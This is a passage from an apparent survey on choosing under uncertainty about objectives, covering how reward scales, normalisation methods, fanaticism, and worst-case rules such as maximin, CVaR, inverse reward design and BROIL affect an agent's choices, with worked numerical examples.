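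Letting credences vary by option is also doubtful because it requires a meaningful zero point for every theory as well as a common unit, and many theories have neither. Under ordinary MEC, adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's values does not affect the choice, because it raises every option's average by the same amount. When credences vary by option, the same addition raises the left room to 8.2 and the right room to only about 3.9, which reverses the choice.

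FROBO's doubt is factual, since it cannot tell whether the blockade will last. It could adjust the values for that doubt and leave its credences unchanged. Suppose it thinks the blockade is equally likely to end or continue, and that the insulin is worth nothing on either theory if it ends. The left room's values fall to 0.5 and 2, for an average of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. The right room's average is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. FROBO still goes to the patient, but the two-level theory now supports that choice.

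## How much does the answer depend on the scale given to each objective?

Changing only the units of one candidate objective can change what an agent chooses if it averages the objectives or guards against the worst case, but not if it follows the most probable objective. The table shows the effect of dividing every R3 score by 10 in the four-option example.

| Option | R1 (0.5) | R2 (0.3) | R3 ÷ 10 (0.2) | Average before | Average after | Lowest before | Lowest after |
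|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.46 | 3 | 0.3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.64 | 2 | 0.2 |

The average now favours D instead of B, and the worst-case rule favours B instead of C. The most probable objective still favours A. Yet R3 is the same objective as before. B is still the best option under it, and the gap between B and A is still ten times the gap between C and A.

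Multiplying a reward function by a positive number k multiplies the value of every policy by k, so the best policy stays the best. In an average over several candidates, though, each objective's scale and credence appear only as a product:

Σ pᵢ × kᵢ × V(π, Rᵢ)

Dividing R3 by 10 therefore has the same effect on the choice as cutting its credence from 20% to about 2.4%. An agent could refine its credences carefully and still have the choice of units cancel the benefit. In this example, B has the highest average if the multiplier on R3 is above about 0.54; otherwise D does.

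Carr explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that the usual assumption is that a theory's numbers carry the same information after someone multiplies them all by a positive number or adds the same amount to each. Adding the same amount to all of one theory's scores never changes which option has the highest average, but it can change the worst-case choice. For example, adding 5 to every R3 score in the original table changes that choice from C to D. When a task takes many steps, adding the same amount to the reward at every step is sure to preserve the highest-average choice only if the agent, unlike the one that stalled in Breakout, cannot affect how long the task lasts.

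### Learned rewards have no natural unit

Rewards inferred from people's comparisons have the same problem, because the data never fix the unit. A fuller version of the Bradley–Terry formula includes a number β for the reliability of the judge:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

If people prefer A in 8 comparisons out of 10, then β × [r(A) − r(B)] is about 1.39, but more comparisons of the same kind will not separate β from the reward gap. A large gap of 13.9 with a careless judge (β = 0.1) produces the same choices as a small gap of 0.139 with a careful one (β = 10). The usual formula sets β to 1, so it measures every reward in units of the judge's noise.

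The scale doesn't matter if there is one judge and the agent only needs to know which answer scores highest. But suppose a developer averages two reward models, one trained on engineers' judgements of whether code is correct and the other on users' judgements of whether answers are safe. On a typical pair, 95% of the engineers agree, but only 60% of the users do. The fitted reward gaps are ln(19) ≈ 2.94 and ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41, so a typical difference in correctness counts about seven times as much as a typical difference in safety. The data don't support that ratio, because the users may find safety hard to judge, or disagree about it, and still care about it more than correctness.

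Scale can matter with a single reward model too. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving the language model away from where it started, so doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Demonstrations don't determine the reward's scale either. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, doubling the reward and halving α, the expert's assumed skill, leaves every prediction unchanged. A prior over both the reward and α, like Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's, then determines the scale, just as a prior can determine which policies look likely.

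Scores for different prompts also have no shared zero. People normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 5 to every score for one prompt and nothing for another without changing any predicted choice. A medical answer that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. These additions don't affect an agent that averages reward models, because it doesn't choose its prompts and each addition raises all the answers to a prompt equally. They can change the choice under a worst-case rule. Suppose one reward model scores answers X and Y at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The lower score is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so an agent using the worst-case rule picks Y. If someone adds 5 to both of the second model's scores, the lower scores become 2 and 1, and the agent picks X.

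Only information from outside the comparisons can fix the scale. A developer could estimate β by testing the judges on pairs with a known gap, but would have to assume that the judges are equally reliable on the pairs that matter. Measuring each score relative to a reference answer to the same prompt would give the scores a common zero, but only by convention. Without outside information, the developer needs a rule for setting the units. Most work on such rules comes from moral philosophy and the economics of comparing people's welfare.

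### Equal ranges, equal variance and a fixed sum

One family of rules rescales each objective using a statistic of its own scores. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that the best available option should get the same value under every moral theory, and so should the worst. Economists call the equivalent for people's preferences the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for giving every theory's scores the same variance instead. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, gives every theory the same total to distribute over the options. In the four-option example, the weighted averages are:

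| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges (worst 0, best 1) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Equal variance (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.64 | 0.54 |
| Fixed sum (100 for each objective) | 20.8 | 30.5 | 15.5 | 33.2 |

All three methods pick D, and dividing R3 by 10 beforehand does not change any of these figures. The methods do not always agree, however, and each has its own faults.

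**Equal ranges** give too much influence to theories that sort options into two groups. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save the person's family. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, lying is as bad under the ban as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the utilitarian theory. With this scaling, the person should tell the truth, even if their credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

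Equal variance reduces this problem because it takes all the options into account, not only the best and worst. With 100 options, a theory that scores half of them 0 and half 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. A theory that scores one option 0, one 1 and the other 98 at 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. After rescaling, the gap between best and worst is about seven times larger under the second theory than under the first.

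Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for equalising the variance of theories' scores, both based on the principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score all options the same cannot affect the choice, and they all lie on one straight line. A theory's distance from this line then measures its influence, and is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. But this assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median, and if it is only the largest difference, the argument supports equalising the range.

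The other argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose an agent knows nothing about how its credence will be divided, and then gives slightly more to one theory. The agent's decisions should then improve slightly by that theory's own standards. Under certain assumptions about the agent's ignorance, this improvement is the same for every theory only if the variances are equal. If one counts only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, one should instead equalise the average difference between pairs of options. Equalising variance is the only method that both arguments can support, which is a reason to prefer it within this family. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same joint work, is less confident and describes the search for a principled method as, in a certain sense, a failure.

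Equal influence is also an odd goal for some problems. It has an obvious appeal where credences represent shares of people, as in Szabo and Modgil's work, because people can be treated unfairly. It's hard to see how a hypothesis could be, and equal variance discards the information that some objectives really do have more at stake. If R3 is the hypothesis that a passenger has a heart condition and will be badly hurt by hard braking, reducing its stakes to match those of the other hypotheses would be a mistake.

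How much of that information it gives up depends on which options go into the calculation. "Narrow" methods use only the options in the current decision. When there are two options, these methods all choose the one with more credence behind it. They can therefore produce the same cycles as My Favourite Option, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove, and they face Gustafsson's objection from the last section.

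Options that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the agent in the four-option example gets a fifth option, E, which scores −50 under R1 and R2 and 0 under R3. E widens the spread of scores under R1 and R2 so much that, after rescaling, the other four options score almost the same under each. The choice moves from D to B under both equal variance and equal ranges. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation can avoid this kind of dependence if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let a single objective decide everything.

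"Broad" methods set each objective's scale once, using all the decisions the agent might face. They avoid the cycles and let a decision about lying have low stakes for a utilitarian and high stakes for a Kantian. But the agent needs a probability distribution over possible decisions and must know roughly where its present options fall among them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard for correct choices and are less concerned with whether anyone could apply it. A developer of reward models could approximate a broad method by measuring the variance of each model's rewards over a fixed set of prompts and answers. The choice of that set would then determine how much a unit of one model's reward counts relative to a unit of another's.

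**A fixed sum** works like a vote in which each voter can split 100 points between the candidates. Leicht argues that this allows for different stakes, because a theory under which the options differ little will spread its points evenly. In the example, one world has a trillion people with a welfare of 100 each, and the other has a hundred people with a welfare of 101 each. Under total utilitarianism, the first world gets almost all 100 points, while under average utilitarianism the points are split about 49.75 to 50.25. But the two theories don't have equal influence, because total utilitarianism decides the choice whenever it has more than about 0.5% of the credence.

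The choice under the fixed sum also depends on where each theory's zero is set. In the four-option example, adding 10 to every R1 score changes no comparison under R1, but it spreads R1's points more evenly and moves the choice from D to B. Leicht expects most numerical theories to provide a meaningful zero, and for the others allows whichever zero best expresses the stakes. Learned reward scores have no such zero, so the method suits them badly.

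Listing D twice, for example as "D today" and "D tomorrow", has the same effect. R1 and R2 then divide their points between the two copies, and B wins. Leicht replies that each option should be weighted by the share of the possibilities it covers, so that two halves of D count as one option. This works if there is a correct way to assign those shares, but Leicht leaves the details for later work.

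### Is there a real exchange rate?

All these methods set a rate by convention. Some philosophers think there are facts about how the stakes under different theories compare, which would make a convention unnecessary or even wrong.

One approach is to find a case where two theories agree and use the difference between the options in that case as a shared unit. But different cases give different units. If total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that average utilitarianism determines them instead if the two agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

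MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale by analogy with mass. On one view of mass, the basic facts are relations such as "heavier than", so it makes no sense to suppose that everything had twice its actual mass. On another view, each object has a mass of its own, and everything could have been twice as massive. MacAskill and colleagues take this second view of choiceworthiness. An option may have different amounts of it depending on which theory is true, and these amounts can be compared in the same way as an object's mass in two possible worlds.

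Their main reason is that two theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio and still differ in how much is at stake. In one version of utilitarianism nobody has rights, while in another people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. Both give the same advice, but a killing seems to matter more under the second. Any method based on the statistics of the scores would treat the two versions as identical.

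Accepting the universal scale requires believing that moral properties exist independently of anyone's opinions. The scale explains what would make an exchange rate correct but not how an agent could find it, so a designer who accepts the scale still has to choose a number for R3.

Constructivist accounts, such as Stefan Riedener's, derive the exchange rate between theories from judgements about what to do. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that favours A and 90% in a theory that favours B. If A is the appropriate choice, then the difference between A and B must be at least nine times as large under the first theory as under the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. In their example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Singer's view of giving. They argue that giving seems appropriate for her only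 because we already sense that more is at stake under Singer's view.

The objection is convincing as a point about what makes a comparison true. Still, the constructivist method could be useful for finding out what people believe. Someone who is confident that B is the right choice in the four-option example must accept a multiplier of at least 0.54 on R3, and can then see what that implies for other decisions. The method can extend a person's judgements to new cases and expose contradictions between them, but it cannot guide someone who has no judgements to start with.

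### Theories without exact numbers

Carr calls finding an exchange rate the easy problem and argues that solving it would leave a harder one. Some moral theories rank options without measuring the distances between them, and an agent cannot average a rank with a number. Converting the other theories to ranks would throw away information, and giving numbers to a theory that only ranks options would add claims that aren't part of it.

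Suppose a person can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999, or bomb a school. If a theory only ranks these options, Leicht would space them equally, which puts giving $4,999 halfway between giving $5,000 and bombing the school. Leicht defends equal spacing as the natural choice when there is no information about the distances between options. Carr uses the same example to argue that a theory that really contained no such information would be absurd, and that perhaps nobody should give it any credence. Many theories that seem only to rank options probably contain some rough information about the distances, for example that the bombing is much worse than either donation.

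Carr represents such a theory by a set of scoring functions, each of which is one way to make the theory exact. The agent relies only on what all the functions have in common. This works for a single theory, but a puzzle arises when the agent combines two. In a version of Carr's example, an agent has two equally credible theories, and each has two readings:

| Theory and reading | A | B |
|---|---|---|
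| Theory 1, first reading | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1, second reading | 0 | 2 |
| Theory 2, first reading | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 2, second reading | 0 | 2 |

If the two theories' first readings go together and their second readings go together, A averages 4.5 on the first pair and 0 on the second, while B averages 1 and 2. A rule that permits any option that is best on some pair therefore permits both. If each theory's first reading instead goes with the other's second reading, A averages 2.5 or 2 and B averages 1.5 both times, so the rule permits only A. An exchange rate doesn't help, because all the scores are already in the same units. Neither theory contains anything that could determine which pairing is correct.

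One way to avoid the puzzle is to use only each option's highest and lowest values, but this loses important information about how the options compare. If you can't decide between a Taiwanese restaurant and an Indian one, a $1 discount makes the Taiwanese meal better than the same meal at full price, but doesn't settle the choice. Yet if both full-price meals have the same highest and lowest values, a rule that uses only these values will rank the discounted meal above both. Allowing every possible pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can discard the knowledge that one theory definitely values an option more than another does.

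Carr prefers to treat the agent as uncertain about how good each available action is compared with the others, rather than about complete theories. An action might be acceptable, not acceptable but not evil, or monstrous. The agent sets how these possibilities compare when it describes them, so it has no further comparison to discover. This is closer to how most people think about a hard decision, but it gives little help to a designer who cannot say how much worse "monstrous" is than "not acceptable". For purely ordinal theories, Carr accepts that the resulting rules would be extremely permissive and rule out little beyond options that are worse in some respect and better in none.

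Reward functions are always numerical, but a milder version of the problem occurs with error-free comparisons. These show only the order of the options, so a reward model trained on them adds distances between options that the judges never expressed.

### Fanaticism

In the extreme case of the scale problem, called fanaticism, an objective with very little credence determines the decision because its stakes are enormous. Suppose the agent in the four-option example adds a fourth objective, R4, with a credence of 0.001, and R4 scores C at 10,000 and everything else at 0. C's average rises from 3 to about 13, well above B's 8.6. The agent now picks C, which used to have the lowest average, because of an objective it thinks is almost certainly wrong. The same would happen with a credence of one in a million if R4 scored C at ten million.

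Infinite stakes cause a worse problem for averaging. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and not lying scores 0, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely bad. The average for lying is minus infinity, as it would be with any credence above zero in the absolutist theory. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely bad, and in others on which each choice is infinitely good. The averages are then undefined, so MEC can't rank the choices.

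Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the conclusion or giving such theories zero or infinitely small credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. No evidence could change the mind of a person with zero credence in a theory, and ruling out a view that serious philosophers have held seems overconfident.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that ordinary expected value has the same problem. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a lottery that will probably do less good but has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. However small the chance, expected value favours the lottery if the prize is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution for uncertainty about facts to work for moral uncertainty too, though they think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. Baker (2024), in *Expected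 Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that it is doubtful whether maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can simply borrow such a solution.

Learned rewards give a further reason for doubt, because comparisons fix only the product of the reward gap and the judge's reliability, β. Suppose a designer takes that product to be 1.39 and treats β as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap is then 1.39 / β, and its average is infinite because of the values of β close to zero. Evidence about an ordinary lottery can show that the prize is smaller than advertised, but more comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out these very large gaps. The designer therefore has to rule out extremely unreliable judges in advance.

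MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that Doug should be unsure about the exchange rate itself. Utilitarianism and absolutism may agree about the value of a life, which makes the lie infinitely worse than letting people die. Or they may agree about how bad a lie is, which makes saving the ten lives infinitely important under utilitarianism. If Doug's credence in this second possibility is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, he should lie. Most people would want this answer, but the reason for it is strange. Two unlikely possibilities with infinite stakes decide everything except ties, and utilitarianism on the first exchange rate can only break those ties, even though it may have nearly all his credence.

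Normalisation limits fanaticism by limiting how far a theory's scores can spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it against a theory that forbids lying unless the lie would do as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Fixing the total points each theory can distribute is stricter, because even an absolutist theory can do no more than put all its points on one option. Leicht accepts that this also limits theories for which very high stakes are well justified, and suggests raising the credence given to them in the decisions where they seem most plausible. Credence would then no longer measure only how likely a theory is to be true.

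Baker argues that normalisation fails as a solution to fanaticism. Equal variance stops a theory from having huge stakes everywhere, but lets it concentrate its influence on a few decisions. If a theory scores all but one of a million equally weighted options the same, the exception lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the average. At a credence of 0.1%, that theory has as much effect on that option as a theory held with certainty that puts the option one standard deviation from the average.

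**Bounded values** limit how good or bad an option can be. With an upper limit of 100 in the example above, R4 adds only 0.1 to C's average, and the agent chooses B again. MacAskill and colleagues mention two problems with bounds. How much a decision matters depends on facts about the past, and the advice becomes bizarre when the world is already close to the bound. If past successes have nearly used up the available value, saving another million lives may count for almost nothing. Setting the limit also requires a unit that applies across theories. If every theory has the same upper and lower bounds and uses the whole range, their ranges are equal again, and the agent tells the murderer at the door the truth.

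**Dropping extreme scores** is the approach of *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024), which defines fanaticism mathematically as a property of the rule that combines the theories and proposes two rules that avoid it. One chooses the option with the highest trimmed mean, the average of an option's scores after removing a fixed share of the weight from the top and bottom. The other chooses the option with the highest median, the result of trimming as much as possible.

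In the original four-option example, trimming 20% of the credence from each end removes B's score of 30. The trimmed means are 5 for A, 3.7 for B, 3 for C and 7 for D, so the agent chooses D. It would still choose D however high R4's score for C was. In Doug's case, any trim of more than 1% lets him tell his lie.

These rules need more comparability between theories than MEC does, because the agent has to compare levels as well as differences across theories to know which scores are extreme. Adding 20 to every R1 score doesn't change MEC's choice, but it changes the choice under 20% trimming from D to B. The rules also discard warnings that deserve attention. If an agent trims 5% from each end, a 4% credence that an option would be catastrophic has no more effect than a 4% credence that it would be slightly worse than expected.

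## When should an agent plan for the worst case?

Planning for the worst case makes most sense when a mistake about the objective could do permanent harm, or when the agent has better grounds for its list of candidate objectives than for the probabilities it gives them. This approach guarantees a minimum reward only for the objectives on the list, so the guarantee may not hold if the true objective is missing. One absurd candidate on the list can also stop the agent from doing anything useful.

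### Three cautious rules

Maximin chooses the policy with the highest value under its least favourable candidate:

max over π of [min over i of V(π, Rᵢ)]

Minimax regret looks at shortfalls from the best available value, V\*(Rᵢ), and makes the largest one as small as possible:

min over π of [max over i of (V\*(Rᵢ) − V(π, Rᵢ))]

The best scores in the four-option example are 10 under R1, 7 under R2 and 30 under R3, which gives these shortfalls:

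| Option | Lowest value | Regret, R1 | Regret, R2 | Regret, R3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses the credences. Maximin picks C, as before, while minimax regret picks B, which is never more than 6 points short of the best option.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does use them. It averages the value over a chosen worst fraction of the distribution. The worst half of D's distribution is made up of 20% from R3, which scores D at 2, and 30% from objectives that score D at 7, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 7) / 0.5 = 5. An agent that maximises CVaR picks C when the fraction is below 25%, D between 25% and about 89%, and B above that. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

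### Why a lottery can beat every option

The first section's coin toss between B and D guaranteed more than C in expectation, and the best lottery guarantees still more. It assigns probability 5/33 to B and 28/33 to D. Its expected score is about 6.55 under R1 and 6.24 under both R2 and R3, so its guarantee is 6.24, more than twice C's. Mixing helps because B and D do badly under different objectives. More weight on B would lower the expected score under R2, and more weight on D would lower it under R3.

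Lotteries can also reduce regret. Taking B about 83% of the time, A 13% and D 4% cuts the largest expected regret from 6 to about 5.1. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same when deciding whether to give a treatment that might help or harm. If the treatment's effect could be anywhere from −2 to +6, always treating risks a regret of 2 and never treating risks 6. Treating with probability 0.75 risks an expected regret of only 1.5 at either extreme.

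These guarantees hold before the draw. Afterwards the agent must carry out either B or D, and either can score as little as 2, less than C's 3. The lottery is therefore better suited to a task the agent repeats many times, dividing the work between B and D, than to a single act it cannot undo.

In choosing the lottery, the maximin agent ignores its actual credences and acts as if they were 0 in R1, 28/33 in R2 and 5/33 in R3. An averaging agent with those credences would value B and D equally, at 6.24, and above the other options. They give no weight to R1, the most probable objective in the original table.

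### Treating a written reward as evidence

People who write a reward function by hand usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes Alice's reward function literally will give lava whatever value the function happens to produce, and may drive into it.

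Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × value, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Here β is the robot's confidence in Alice's skill as a designer. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a posterior over intended rewards. Because the training environment contains no lava, Alice's choice is equally consistent with rewards that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it. The posterior therefore remains uncertain about the reward for lava but becomes more certain about the rewards for dirt and grass.

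Averaging ignores how uncertain the reward is. Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 points of travel, and the lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or 10. Crossing gains 2 points on average, so a robot that plans with the mean reward crosses. In the worst case crossing loses 8 points, so a worst-case planner goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot could tell the terrain types apart, including lava. In the harder one, it received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain, and had no label for lava. In that version, the written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted it to the raw numbers by linear regression or attached it to the output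 of a classifier trained on the three known terrains. They counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal ones in both versions. They did almost as well with raw numbers as with terrain labels. The classifier made the task harder for every method because it had to put lava in one of the three known categories and sometimes labelled it a target. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

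Some of this success came from choosing the right kind of caution, since the researchers compared several planners on these types of problem before the main experiment and kept the best. Taking the worst sampled reward separately at each step worked better than taking one worst reward for the whole trajectory, because a single sample rarely captured the worst case for every terrain. But the stepwise method can guard against a combination of rewards that no single sample contains.

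The planner also needed a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate's scores can change a worst-case choice, as the last section showed. If the robot measures every action relative to one of them, it will take that one unless another is better under every sampled reward. The researchers tried scoring the robot's starting state as zero under every candidate, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. They also tried scoring the average behaviour from training as zero, which makes the robot fall back on that behaviour instead. The second worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

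Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Penalizing uncertainty by subtracting standard deviations from the mean reward has the same drawback, because a standard deviation counts possible good surprises against an option as much as bad ones. In a small grid world, Bajgar and colleagues had an agent decide whether to cut through a square with an unknown reward. The mean reward was 8.0 for cutting through and 5.2 for going round. When they subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the value of cutting through dropped to 2.7 and the agent went round.

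### Mixing the average with the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, wanted something between the average and the single worst reward. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × E[V(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[V(π, R)]

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At 1 the agent plans with the posterior mean reward, and at 0 it cares only about the tail. In the four-option example, with the worst 20% as the tail, the agent picks C when λ is below about 0.15 and B when it is higher. The tail covers doubt about the reward function. Bad luck in the environment enters only through each policy's expected return.

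BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints. It uses another way of writing CVaR, where f is the chosen fraction:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/f) × Σ pᵢ × max(0, σ − V(π, Rᵢ))]

For D and the worst half, the best σ is 7, and the formula gives 7 − 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 5, as before. The program treats the policy's occupancies as unknowns. Its constraints make the discounted visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Each V(π, Rᵢ) is linear in the occupancies, and one extra unknown per sampled reward represents its max(0, …) term. Dividing each action's occupancy by the total for its state gives the policy.

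Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds to solve on a laptop. Value at risk, a related measure, is the threshold where the tail begins. It is much harder to optimise (NP-hard) and doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond that threshold.

In the first test, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of its ageing machines. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but it has a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from an assumed prior and used the worst 1% as the tail. The policy optimised for the mean reward never replaced anything. The policy optimised only for the tail always replaced parts in the oldest of the four states, and sometimes did so in the second and third. Policies optimised for a mix of the two had a slightly lower average return but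 did much better in the tail.

The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions. The cautious policy therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, which is usually the part of a distribution people know least about.

### Learning from an expert as a game

An older approach to caution uses an expert as the reference point and has no posterior. The agent picks a policy, an opponent picks the reward function, and the agent's score is its margin over the expert:

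max over π of [min over R of (V(π, R) − V(expert, R))]

Copying the expert exactly gives a margin of 0 under every reward function, so the best policy can always guarantee at least that. Whether the agent can guarantee more depends on which reward functions the opponent may choose. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the expert collects 3 units of one and 5 of the other. If the weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, a policy that collects 4 and 6 beats the expert by 1 whatever the weights are. If the opponent can also reverse the signs of the weights, it can penalise any departure from the expert, so the agent can do no better than match the expert's 3 and 5.

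*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) trains two players against each other, one choosing the policy and the other choosing the cost. It bounds how much worse the agent does than the expert by the two players' regrets plus an error due to the limited number of demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, a linear-programming version of this game. The agent had to reach the exit in the bottom right of a grid with red and white squares that carried unknown penalties. It saw one demonstration, which stayed on white, and didn't know whether to take a shortcut through red from the top right. The policy optimized for the mean reward took the shortcut. The LPAL policy avoided red but was also optimized to match the demonstrator's feature counts, so it moved partly at random and did not always reach the exit quickly.

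When BROIL optimized only the worst-case tail of its margin over the demonstrator, its route avoided red squares completely. When it optimized only the worst-case tail of the absolute return, its route crossed one red square. Some of the 2,000 sampled rewards penalized white squares too, so a long detour over white was also risky. An instruction to be cautious is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether return is measured absolutely or relative to the demonstrator, since caution can justify either route.

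BROIL did better than LPAL both on average and in the tail, but both measures come from the posterior that BROIL was designed to optimise, and there was no hidden true reward to test against. This is good evidence that the optimisation works, but much weaker evidence that the demonstrator would prefer the resulting policy.

### From small grids to robots

BROIL needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements by adjusting the policy in small steps. At each step, their method scores the current policy under every sampled reward function. The fraction f under which the policy does worst form the tail, and each of these gets a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/f. The rest get λ. With λ at 0.5 and a 5% tail, the weights are 10.5 and 0.5, so a reward function in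 the tail counts 21 times as much as one outside it.

In one test, a robot crossed a field with grey patches of uncertain value. A patch was worth 50 with probability 0.4, 40 with 0.3, 0 with 0.2, −40 with 0.05 and −500 with 0.05, for an average of 5. (The printed reward formula reverses these signs, but the description and results fit the values given here.) The robot drove through the patches when λ was high and went round almost all of them when it was low. But the policy trained with the most cautious setting, λ at 0, which counts only the tail, did worse than the one at 0.2 on both the average and the tail because training became unstable.

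Two other tasks used rewards inferred from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The table compares the method with an agent trained on the mean reward and one trained on the maximum-likelihood reward.

| Task and measure | Mean and CVaR | Mean reward | Maximum-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litter robot: pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Litter robot: steps in forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
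| Robot arm: steps at target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |
| Robot arm: steps in uncertain area | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |

Surprisingly, the cautious litter robot was also the busiest. Under the mean reward, staying in the permitted area was worth about as much as picking up litter, so an agent could score well by doing little. Some sampled rewards penalised the permitted area, and an agent had to collect litter to do well under those too. Javed and colleagues reported 0.8 as the best λ for this task and used 0.15 for the arm. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't find the best λ by checking the score.

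### Which candidates belong on the list?

Maximin is very sensitive to objectives that the agent considers extremely unlikely. Suppose the agent in the four-option example adds a fourth objective that scores everything 0, with a credence of one in a million. Ng and Russell found that no demonstration can rule out this all-zero reward function. Every option, including doing nothing, now has a lowest score of 0, so all the options tie under maximin. If the new objective instead scores doing nothing at 0 and everything else at −1, an agent using maximin does nothing.

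CVaR limits this problem, because a candidate with a credence of one in a million makes up very little of a 20% tail. Minimax regret also works in both examples. Every option has zero regret under the all-zero objective, and the other objective adds a regret of only 1, so the agent still picks B.

But minimax regret depends on options that the agent rejects. Suppose a new option E scores 40 under R1, 0 under R2 and −10 under R3. B's largest regret rises to 36, which is how far it falls short of E under R1. A's largest regret stays at 30 and E's is 40, so adding E makes the agent switch from B to A.

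For a continuous range of rewards, someone also has to set the limits that Lazzati and Metelli found worst-case methods need. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, limit the set with a correlation. They start from a written reward and a trusted reference policy, and admit every reward function that has correlation r with the written one over the reference policy's behaviour. If the true reward is in this set, the new policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

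r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is the gain in the written reward, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy's occupancies differ from the reference policy's. If G is 1 and D is 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy.

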